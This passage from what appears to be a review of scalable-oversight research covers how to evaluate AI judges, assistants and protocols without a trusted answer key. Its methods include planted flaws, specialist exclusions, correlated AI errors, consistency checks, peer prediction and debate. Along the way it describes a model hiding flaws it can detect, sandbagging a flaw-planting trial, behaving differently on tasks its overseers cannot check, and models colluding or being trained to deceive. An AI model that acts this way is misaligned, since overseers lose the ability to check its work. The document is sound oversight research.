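Leike's main reply is to have AI systems plant the flaws. These flaws should be closer to the errors AI systems really make, and might include kinds that people wouldn't think of. In the 2024 talk, he also proposed training models to make the flaws as subtle and severe as possible.

He also suggested discarding the flaws that people find. This better tests whether a protocol helps with hard cases, but it makes error seeding unreliable, because the remaining flaws are harder to find than the planter's usual ones by an unknown amount. It can also exaggerate a protocol's benefit. If the experimenter discards every flaw that a group of unaided judges found, that group necessarily scores zero on the rest, so the baseline has to come from new judges.

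Using the same model to plant flaws and to help judges may have an advantage. Leike reasons that if a model can plant a flaw, a copy of it should be able to recognise the flaw. He proposes training one copy to tell original answers from altered ones, then checking how often another copy names the flaw when asked for criticism. If the first copy detects flaws much more often than the second names them, that would suggest that the assistant fails to report problems it can detect.

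A small gap is less reassuring than Leike hopes, because the trained detector may miss flaws too. McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 per cent of the time in the tenth of cases where their largest detector was most confidently wrong. A model could also plant easy flaws and keep the hardest ones to find out of the trial, which would make the judges' high score misleading.

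Even with a cooperative model, somebody has to confirm that each change makes the answer worse. Filan raised this with Leike in the interview, asking whether the procedure might reward finding things that merely look like problems. Leike answered that people can check the model's stated reason for a flaw, which is much easier than finding the flaw, but conceded that the result is "not truly ground truth".

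A person must be able to confirm each planted error, which limits how strange the errors can be. For example, a person can confirm that a plan tests a model on its own training questions once somebody points it out. But if the explanation of an error is too long or difficult for anyone to follow, nobody can confirm that the error belongs in the key, even if an AI system planted it.

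## Making a stronger human key with specialists and AI help

Planting a flaw in an answer gives researchers a key for that flaw but not for the rest of the answer. Other researchers have tried to build a key for the whole answer, using either several people who each know part of it or people working with AI.

### Specialists who can only rule an option out

A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart is not the cause. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) build an answer key from such judgements. They assume multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is correct. A yes identifies the answer, while a no rules out only that option.

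The experimenter can estimate a model's accuracy from the ruled-out options alone. Let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy, and r the share of questions on which the model picks the option that the specialist ruled out. If the specialists make no mistakes, a model that is right can't have picked a ruled-out option. A model that is wrong has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. Because the experimenter chose the specialist at random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so it matches the model's choice with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

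r = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

Suppose a model picks the ruled-out option on 8 per cent of four-option questions. Those picks make up a third of its mistakes, so its estimated error rate is 3 × 8 per cent, or 24 per cent, and its estimated accuracy is 76 per cent.

The estimate is right on average but noisy. To match the precision of one full answer, an experimenter needs 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions, which is about 3.6 in this example. With 300 exclusions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 85 per cent, compared with 71 to 81 for 300 full answers. More options require many more exclusions. With 16 options and a model that is right 20 per cent of the time, it takes 71 exclusions to match one full answer.

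Yin and colleagues tried the formula on small OpenAI models, using 300 exclusions per run (120 for GPQA) and averaging three runs.

| Test | Options | Accuracy by the full key (%) | Estimate from exclusions (%) | Standard error of one run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 10 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 8.0 |
| MedQA, medical exams | 4 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 2.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 9.4 |
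| MATH, answers only | 5 | 44.2 | 48.4 | 7.7 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 80.4 | 5.0 |

No specialists took part, and the researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers. The results therefore confirm the algebra and show how noisy its estimates are, but not whether real specialists rule options out reliably. The same is true of two tests meant to be closer to practice, which involved sorting Japanese company reports into 16 industries and medical abstracts by type of disease.

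They also used exclusions in place of answers to guide two programs that design AI agents automatically, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three tests. One program did better on GPQA when guided by the raw share of ruled-out options avoided than by the converted estimate (47.2 per cent against 42.4), but did better on the medical abstracts with the converted estimate (67.8 against 61.6). Yin and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise in the converted estimate. But the two scores always rank agents in the same order if they come from the same exclusions, so chance in the search may explain much of the difference.

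### When specialists choose what to exclude

The formula fails if specialists choose which option to rule out, because they will probably start with the obviously wrong ones. Suppose the 76 per cent model makes all its mistakes by choosing the same kind of tempting wrong option. Random exclusion rules out that option a third of the time, so the model picks an excluded option on 8 per cent of questions. If specialists rule it out only one time in ten, that figure drops to 2.4 per cent and the model's estimated accuracy rises to 93 per cent. If they never rule it out, the estimate rises to 100 per cent. Asking specialists to rule out the most plausible wrong option makes the estimate too low, at 28 per cent.

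People do show such preferences. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) showed Mechanical Turk workers a picture with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to pick a wrong one. For pictures of vehicles, the workers tended to pick animal names, and overall they favoured labels that are easy to recognise, such as "pizza". *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes the imbalance in one of these collections as relatively low, with a ratio of about 1.56, but even a mild preference matters if the options people pick less often are the ones that fool the model.

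The workers also ruled out the correct label 2.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, depending on the collection. These mistakes have a large effect because the formula multiplies them by K − 1. If 4 per cent of exclusions ruled out the right answer, the estimate for the 76 per cent model would fall to about 68 per cent. Specialists answering yes or no about their own field may well be more careful than people labelling pictures for a fraction of a cent each.

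The method also requires a reliable specialist for every option. With these specialists, an experimenter can ask one after another until somebody says yes or only one option is left. With four options, this takes an average of 2.25 specialist answers per question. For the 76 per cent model, this approach gives about the same precision per specialist answer as the random method when the yeses are counted too, and it produces a complete key. Partitioned supervision therefore suits tasks that are too broad for any one person. It doesn't supply a key for a task that is beyond all the specialists together, such as diagnosing a disease that none of them would recognise.

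### Answers from people with an assistant

A team without the right specialists could give ordinary people an AI assistant and use their answers as the key. Jain and colleagues got their best fact-checking results by dividing the work between AI and people. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and accepted its majority verdict if more than 62 per cent of the usable runs agreed. People judged the remaining 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The combined verdicts were 89.3 per cent accurate, or 91.3 per cent when people could see the evidence the AI had found.

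If those verdicts became an answer key, about 9 per cent of it would be wrong. The team also needed trusted labels to choose the 62 per cent cut-off for handing over to people, and to discover that people did better than the AI below that cut-off.

The pooled answers of Bowman and colleagues' assisted judges matched QuALITY's key 86 per cent of the time. If those answers had been the key, about one in seven would have been wrong. A perfect model would have scored 86 per cent, and a model that gave the same answers as the judges, mistakes included, would have scored 100 per cent.

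A model also tends to score higher against a key made with its help. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label themes in conversations about Covid vaccination. Five people labelled each extract, and a theme entered the key if at least three of them chose it. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels by F1, which is higher when a model finds more of the themes in the key and adds fewer others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against a key from people working alone and 0.79 against a key from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions instead.

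The suggestions also changed the content of the key. People working alone found the theme of basing decisions on data in four of 200 extracts, while people who saw GPT-4's labels found it in 19. People with suggestions reported more confidence and did no worse on questions checking that they understood the task, so the researchers could not have detected the change from either measure. The themes are a matter of interpretation, and some suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. Still, an experimenter who sees only the key made with suggestions can't separate those improvements from deference to the model.

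### Assistants trained on easier tasks

Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies this idea recursively to a hierarchy of tasks. People can judge level-one tasks reliably by themselves, and developers use those judgements to train an assistant. That assistant helps people judge level-two tasks, which they can't judge alone. Developers then use the assisted judgements to train a level-two assistant, which helps with level three, and so on.

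Leike gives the example of a large codebase written by an AI system. A person would miss many of the bugs, but could confirm one after an assistant points to the faulty line and gives an input that triggers it. If showing the bug requires a long and complicated test, the person may need a second assistant to look for errors in the test.

The approach depends on checking work being easier than doing it, which Leike expects to be true of a lot of research, including alignment research. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests the related idea that people who can't judge an answer may be able to judge a criticism of it, or a criticism of that criticism. It reports encouraging results with human judges, but also that the AI systems of the time were notably weak at these higher-order criticisms.

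People need the assistant because they can't judge the harder task, so they also can't tell whether the assistant is reliable on it. Its record on easier tasks is evidence only if its reliability carries over to harder ones, and measuring that would require the answer key that the assistant is supposed to help make. Leike acknowledges that knowing when to trust the assistant is a core open problem. An assistant might also detect that a task is too hard for its overseers to check, and behave differently on it.

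The circularity affects some entries in the key more than others. A person who confirms a bug that the assistant reported can mark the program as faulty without trusting the assistant, but when the assistant finds nothing, marking the program as sound means trusting that it didn't miss a bug. An experimenter could therefore rely on an assisted key more for measuring whether judges accept bad work than for measuring whether they reject good work. Accepting bad work is usually the more serious mistake in oversight, but measuring it still depends on the confirmed bugs being typical of all bugs, including those the assistant misses.

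### More research, more confidence in the wrong answer

Two studies by Recchia and colleagues suggest that giving people enough time to check what the AI tells them is not a sufficient safeguard.

In the first, each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly. After chatting with the model, they got 72 of these questions right, or 37.5 per cent. In 20 of those 72 chats, the model had switched to the right answer and stuck to it, so the participant didn't have to catch a mistake. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways. On average, chatting moved people towards the model's original answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. It multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 2.2 when it was wrong and about 4.5 when it was right.

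The second study gave people far more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each, on law, surgery and Lojban, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

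Participants with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat GPT-4. In the first wave of 67 people, the list appeared to lower accuracy (72 per cent against 74, p = 0.027). That difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have worked.

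Doing research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, and the bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and people who verified one of them may have taken that as support for the conclusion.

The average results hide this problem. Among participants without the list, research multiplied the odds they gave to the correct answer by about 2.2. Successful checking would improve the average, but so would simply becoming surer of everything GPT-4 had told them, because three quarters of it was true.

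Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 per cent, so GPT-4's answers did not make the others less accurate overall. But scores varied much more without the AI, with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 4 to 6. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 participants in the main groups, and the worst two scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to establish much, but we would expect this pattern if seeing GPT-4's answer pulled everyone towards its level of accuracy.

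People who answer independently make a better answer key than people who have all seen the same AI answer, even if both groups have the same average accuracy. People who make different mistakes can outvote one another's errors, whereas people who have all read the same wrong answer are likely to agree on it. QuALITY's untimed readers had plenty of time, and they also formed their opinions without first seeing an AI's answer. A team that wants AI help should at least record each person's own answer before showing them the AI's.

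### The strongest model as the key

The simplest replacement for a careful reader is the most accurate AI model available. GPT-4o matched QuALITY's key more often than Bowman and colleagues' pooled judges did, and current models are stronger. In physics, Ansari and colleagues found many cases where a model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong. So on some subjects, an AI-written key would already contain fewer errors than a human-written one.

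But a key made from a model's answers marks better answers wrong and gives credit for mistakes that match its own. Suppose the key model is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. A weaker model is wrong on 20, including eight of those 10, and gives the same wrong answer as the key on six of them. It matches the key on 78 questions where both are right and six where both are wrong, so it scores 84 per cent instead of its true 80. A stronger model is wrong on only three questions, all among the key's 10, and matches the key's mistake on two. It scores 92 per cent instead of 97, so the measured gap between the two models is eight points instead of 17.

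Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) when they used models' answers as keys for exam questions. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the key model, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones. Across 71 models, when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

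More recent measurements support the same conclusion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a standard test, the models were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If each judge is wrong on 8 per cent of pairs, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 0.6 per cent. Any two of these models would both be wrong on about 5 per cent, which is more than half of each model's mistakes.

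Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. Asking all three models therefore provides little more independent evidence than asking one. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the models averaged 71 per cent and their majority vote got only 68.

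A larger panel doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

Some of these figures probably exaggerate the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors. Mistakes in the human key also inflate the measurements, because two models that both give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question appear to share an error. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10 per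 cent of their labels, the correlation barely changed, but they did this with weaker models that were wrong more than a third of the time. For a model that is wrong on only 8 per cent of pairs, a few bad labels could account for much of its apparent error.

Taking the key from a different company's model is a weak safeguard, since Hossain and colleagues found that models' errors were about as correlated between companies as within the same company. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the standard test, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three models (91.5 per cent against 93.3).

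Kim et al. and Hossain et al. both recommend checking AI judges against a sample of trusted answers, to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. This would work well on tasks where careful people can supply a few hundred answers but not many thousands, though not on superhuman tasks, where nobody can supply the sample.

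## Scores from agreement, consistency and persuasion

Experimenters who can't get even a small sample of trusted answers can still evaluate a judge, model or protocol with label-free scores, which need no answer key. These scores measure how often judges agree, how often a model contradicts itself, how well one model's answers predict another's, or how often a debater wins. Researchers have tested each of these against an answer key on questions that had one.

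### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose two judges answer the same two-option questions, the first with accuracy a₁ and the second with accuracy a₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of questions on which they agree is

p = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

which rearranges to

2p − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

One pair of judges gives one equation with two unknowns. A third judge adds two more pairs but only one more unknown, so there are three equations for three accuracies. Writing p₁₂ for the agreement between judges 1 and 2, and so on, the first judge's accuracy follows from

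2a₁ − 1 = √[(2p₁₂ − 1)(2p₁₃ − 1) / (2p₂₃ − 1)].

For example, if judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, the formula gives accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent without an answer key. The experimenter must assume that the judges do better than chance, because judges with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would agree at the same rates.

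The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often have to assess a test without knowing for certain who is ill. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when the true entries were unknown. Their method estimates the true entries from the observers' reports, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It then re-estimates each observer's reliability from those entries, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

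Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate both tests' error rates if doctors apply them to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population supplies three independent figures: the shares of people who test positive on both tests, on only the first, and on only the second. That makes six figures for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the prevalence in each population. An oversight experimenter could do the same with two judges and two batches of AI answers, one with more mistakes than the other. But each judge would have to be equally accurate on both batches, which is doubtful if one batch has more mistakes because its questions are harder.

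### When judges share mistakes

All of these methods assume that judges make their mistakes independently. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this assumption may be nearly true for advisers who have not communicated or for algorithms built on different principles.

Three independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time are both wrong, in any pair, on 4 per cent of questions. They agree on 68 per cent, and the formula correctly gives 80 per cent. Now suppose that any two of them are wrong together on 10 per cent of questions, although each is still right 80 per cent of the time. They are both right on 70 per cent, so they agree on 80 per cent. The formula then gives

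2a − 1 = √(2 × 0.80 − 1) = √0.6 ≈ 0.775,

or an accuracy of about 89 per cent. Shared mistakes have cut the estimated error rate almost in half.

This can happen even when the judges don't influence one another. If they all get the easy half of the questions right and are right 60 per cent of the time on the hard half, their average accuracy is again 80 per cent. If their mistakes on the hard half are independent, any two judges are both wrong on 8 per cent of all questions, and the estimate rises to 86 per cent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the medical equivalent, in which all the tests miss mild cases more often than severe ones.

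The formula can also rank judges wrongly. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, judges 1 and 2 are wrong together on 10 per cent of questions, and judge 3's errors are independent of theirs. The formula gives 89 per cent for each of the first two and 73 per cent for the third. A team that used one person and two models from the same company might conclude that the person was the weakest judge, even though the person was as accurate as the models and only made different mistakes.

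The formula would have overestimated the accuracy of the AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. Each judge was right on about 92 per cent of the standard pairs, but any two were both wrong on about 5 per cent, so the formula would have given their accuracy as about 97 per cent.

More data of the same kind won't fix this. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023), the agreement equations have a separate term for correlated errors, which is independent of the judges' error rates. With three judges, there are then three agreement rates but six unknowns: three accuracies and three rates of shared error. An experimenter needs information from another source, such as a set of questions with an answer key.

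A simulation of medical tests found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth (*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*). That may not hold for judges who share many mistakes. In the example with 10 per cent shared errors, scoring one judge against another gives an accuracy of 80 per cent, which happens to be correct, while the formula gives 89 per cent.

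Disagreement between two judges limits how accurate they can both be, whether or not their errors are independent. When they choose different answers to a two-option question, one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. Judges who disagree on 32 per cent of questions can't both be more than 84 per cent accurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses limits like this to raise an alarm when the judges can't all be as accurate as the experimenter requires. Two judges who agree on every question never set off the alarm, even if they are always wrong.

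### Making AI judges agree

If agreement tracked correctness, a change that made judges agree more would also bring them closer to the answer key. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The judges scored texts using a rubric (written instructions about what to look for).

An editing model split each rubric into clauses. The judges applied every clause to a set of practice texts, and the editing model then rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of the other clauses in the same way. The researchers reserved human ratings for checking the results.

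Experts rated 320 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when the judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Kendall's tau is 1 when the panel ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
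|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). The judges' agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), which rules out a large improvement but not a small one. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

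Han and Kim suggest that the editor has to pick one reading of an ambiguous clause without knowing which one the experts intended, and that the judges then agree on that reading whether or not it matches the experts'. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the judges may have found the editor's wording unusually easy to agree on.

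A preliminary check found a mistake that measuring agreement between judges would have hidden. Under one clause, a medical reply passes only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. The researchers gave the judges a reply made up entirely of requests for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, then marked it as a pass. GPT-6 Luna also passed it.

### Catching contradictions

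A single AI system's answers can also be checked against each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for groups of questions whose true answers must be related in a way people can verify, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one.

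They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 on 20.2 per cent of 200,000 random boards, and by more than 0.5 on 0.09 per cent. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because the move let White force checkmate. An amateur could see the contradiction without being able to evaluate the position.

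Serious contradictions like these were rare, and became rarer when the program searched further ahead. A search designed to find bad cases found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling. The number of failures depends on how hard the experimenter looks, so two systems can be compared only if the same search is used on both.

Consistency checks also work on decisions that have no agreed right answer. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

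Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. Suppose a judge separately answers "is this claim true?" and "is this claim false?" for each of 100 claims, and contradicts itself on 20 of them. Each contradictory pair contains one right answer and one wrong answer. In each of the other 80 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong, so the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. With no contradictions, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

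More demanding checks rule out some of these possibilities, but they can't rule out a consistent but false view of the world. They can also wrongly flag a sound answer if a supposed paraphrase differs slightly in meaning, so Fluri and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand.

### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A consistency score that can't prove any answer right might still be useful for ranking systems, if more consistent systems tend to be more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on forecasting questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study but occurred after the models' training data ended. They measured a model's inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. For example, a model that gives both main parties a 60 per cent chance of winning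 the same US presidential election would lose money to anyone who bet against both.

They then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a correlation near 1 means that the more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
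| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best. For this check, a forecaster gives the probability of one event, the probability of a second event if the first happens, and the probability of both. A forecaster who gives a party a 40 per cent chance of winning, and a 50 per cent chance of cutting taxes if it wins, should give a 20 per cent chance to both. One of the ten checks was likely to do well by luck, but this one did well on both sets of questions.

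Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited range of forecasters, and that part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. Error rates on the MMLU exam questions also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check had a stronger correlation than MMLU, but the negation check had a weaker one on the news questions.

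The link between consistency and accuracy weakened when they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. If the model gave an event 50 per cent and its negation 60 per cent, the adjustment would move them to about 45 and 55. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between a question and its negation fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. A developer who trained a model to pass consistency checks could therefore raise its score without making it more accurate.

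### Giving the same answer every time

A simpler check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly, perhaps in different words, and trust the answer if it stays the same. This assumes that the model's mistakes will vary while its correct answers will not.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested the assumption on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each question, for instance with the options in a different order or irrelevant text added. The model's answer to the original question was wrong 34 per cent of the time when its answers varied a lot across versions, and 6 per cent of the time when they were highly consistent.

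But about 90 per cent of the answers were highly consistent, so this group still contained 60 per cent of all the mistakes. In 78 per cent of these mistakes, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so a stricter consistency threshold would not have removed them. Asking a second model was not a reliable remedy either, because both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they shared, while independent errors would have produced about 45 such cases.

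Consistency is even less useful for comparing models. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate computing course put difficult science questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On the questions given to both models, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 82 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on only 48 per cent of those questions, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. An experimenter judging by consistency, with no answer key, would therefore have preferred the less accurate model.

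When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time, only slightly below the model's overall error rate of 52 per cent. GPT-4.1 is old, but *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) shows the same problem in a vision test. Models had to say which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed, and all the symbols on a chart pointed the same way. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, gave all the symbols on a chart the same direction 96 per cent of the time, so it would have passed a consistency check. But it was right only 43 per cent of the time, the lowest accuracy of the systems tested.

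### Predicting what others will answer

Peer prediction scores people or models by how well they can anticipate one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. The slides for a talk on the work introduce the method with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3?

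The answer is four, because the larger circumference is three times the smaller one and travelling around the circle adds one more turn. Most people say three because they consider only the circumferences. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American university entrance exam, and the people who set it got it wrong.

Suppose Alice knows that the answer to a puzzle is four, Bob thinks it is three, and each is asked what the other will say. Alice can guess that Bob will fall for the obvious answer, three, while Bob wrongly expects Alice to say three as well. A simple rule is that whoever predicts the other's answer more accurately is the better expert. Someone who can't solve the puzzle can apply this rule by comparing the predictions with the answers.

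The rule assumes that Alice and Bob report honestly, started with the same beliefs about the world, and drew correct conclusions from what they learned. Without the last two assumptions, Alice might predict Bob better only because she knows more about him than about circles. If people don't have to report honestly, someone could answer the puzzle at random, making their own answer impossible to predict, while still predicting everyone else honestly.

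To deal with dishonesty, Qiu and colleagues stop asking participants for predictions and give that job to a third party, here called Carol. Carol estimates how likely Bob is to give the answer he gave, first without seeing Alice's answer and then after reading it. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

If Alice's answer raises Carol's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, Alice scores log(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92 using natural logarithms. If it lowers the estimate to 10 per cent, she scores about −0.69. Carol earns points for accurate estimates. The final score is an average over every pair of participants, and over the Carols if there are several.

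They prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs, no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. A second theorem weakens the shared-belief condition if there are many participants and Carols with varied beliefs.

Honesty here means reporting what one believes, so honestly reporting a misconception that everybody shares earns a good score. The slides also describe a case in which Alice knows something that nobody else does, and is aware of this. Revealing it won't help Carol predict anyone, so the score gives Alice no reason to mention it, even though it could be the information people need on a superhuman task.

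The theorems also don't cover collusion. If all the participants agreed to say "true" when they believed "false" and "false" when they believed "true", each answer would be just as useful for predicting the others, and Carol would have no reason to mark anyone down. Qiu and colleagues hope that a large and varied group would make such agreements harder, but call this a heuristic.

They tested the method on about 37,000 questions from ordinary exams and reading tests, with the answer keys held back. First they trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a model with only 135 million parameters as Carol. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than having either the same small model or one with seven billion parameters judge the answers directly.

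In further tests, peer prediction could still distinguish honest models from deceptive ones when the models were more than 100 times larger than Carol. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

These results are encouraging for oversight by a weaker judge, but the test conditions favored the method. In the training experiment, the researchers told only one of the four models to deceive, so a participant trying to predict the others did best by answering sincerely. The deceptive models had been told to mislead and had not learned to beat the score. The questions also had known answers, which similar models can often work out. The experiment doesn't show what happens when most participants share the same mistake.

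### Measuring persuasion

In debates and consultancies, an experimenter can record how often an adviser persuades the judge. Khan and colleagues wanted such measures because a developer could use them to improve debaters on questions without an answer key.

Their basic measure is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a particular debater's answer. Because one answer is often easier to defend, the two debaters swap sides and the experimenter averages the results. To compare many debaters who haven't all met, the researchers convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share

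1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. A debater rated 100 points higher should win 64 per cent, and one rated 200 points higher should win 76 per cent. Neither measure uses the correct answers.

They did have QuALITY's answer key, so they could also measure accuracy. They had selected the human judges partly for agreeing with one another. These judges and an AI judge performed as follows.

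| What the judge had | Human accuracy (%) | AI judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two options only | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| The whole story | Not tested | 92.5 |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Being able to question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies.

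To find out whether persuasive debaters help or harm the judge, the researchers made 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. Some debaters wrote several versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Others revised their arguments in response to criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a different set of questions, and measured how often the judge picked the correct answer.

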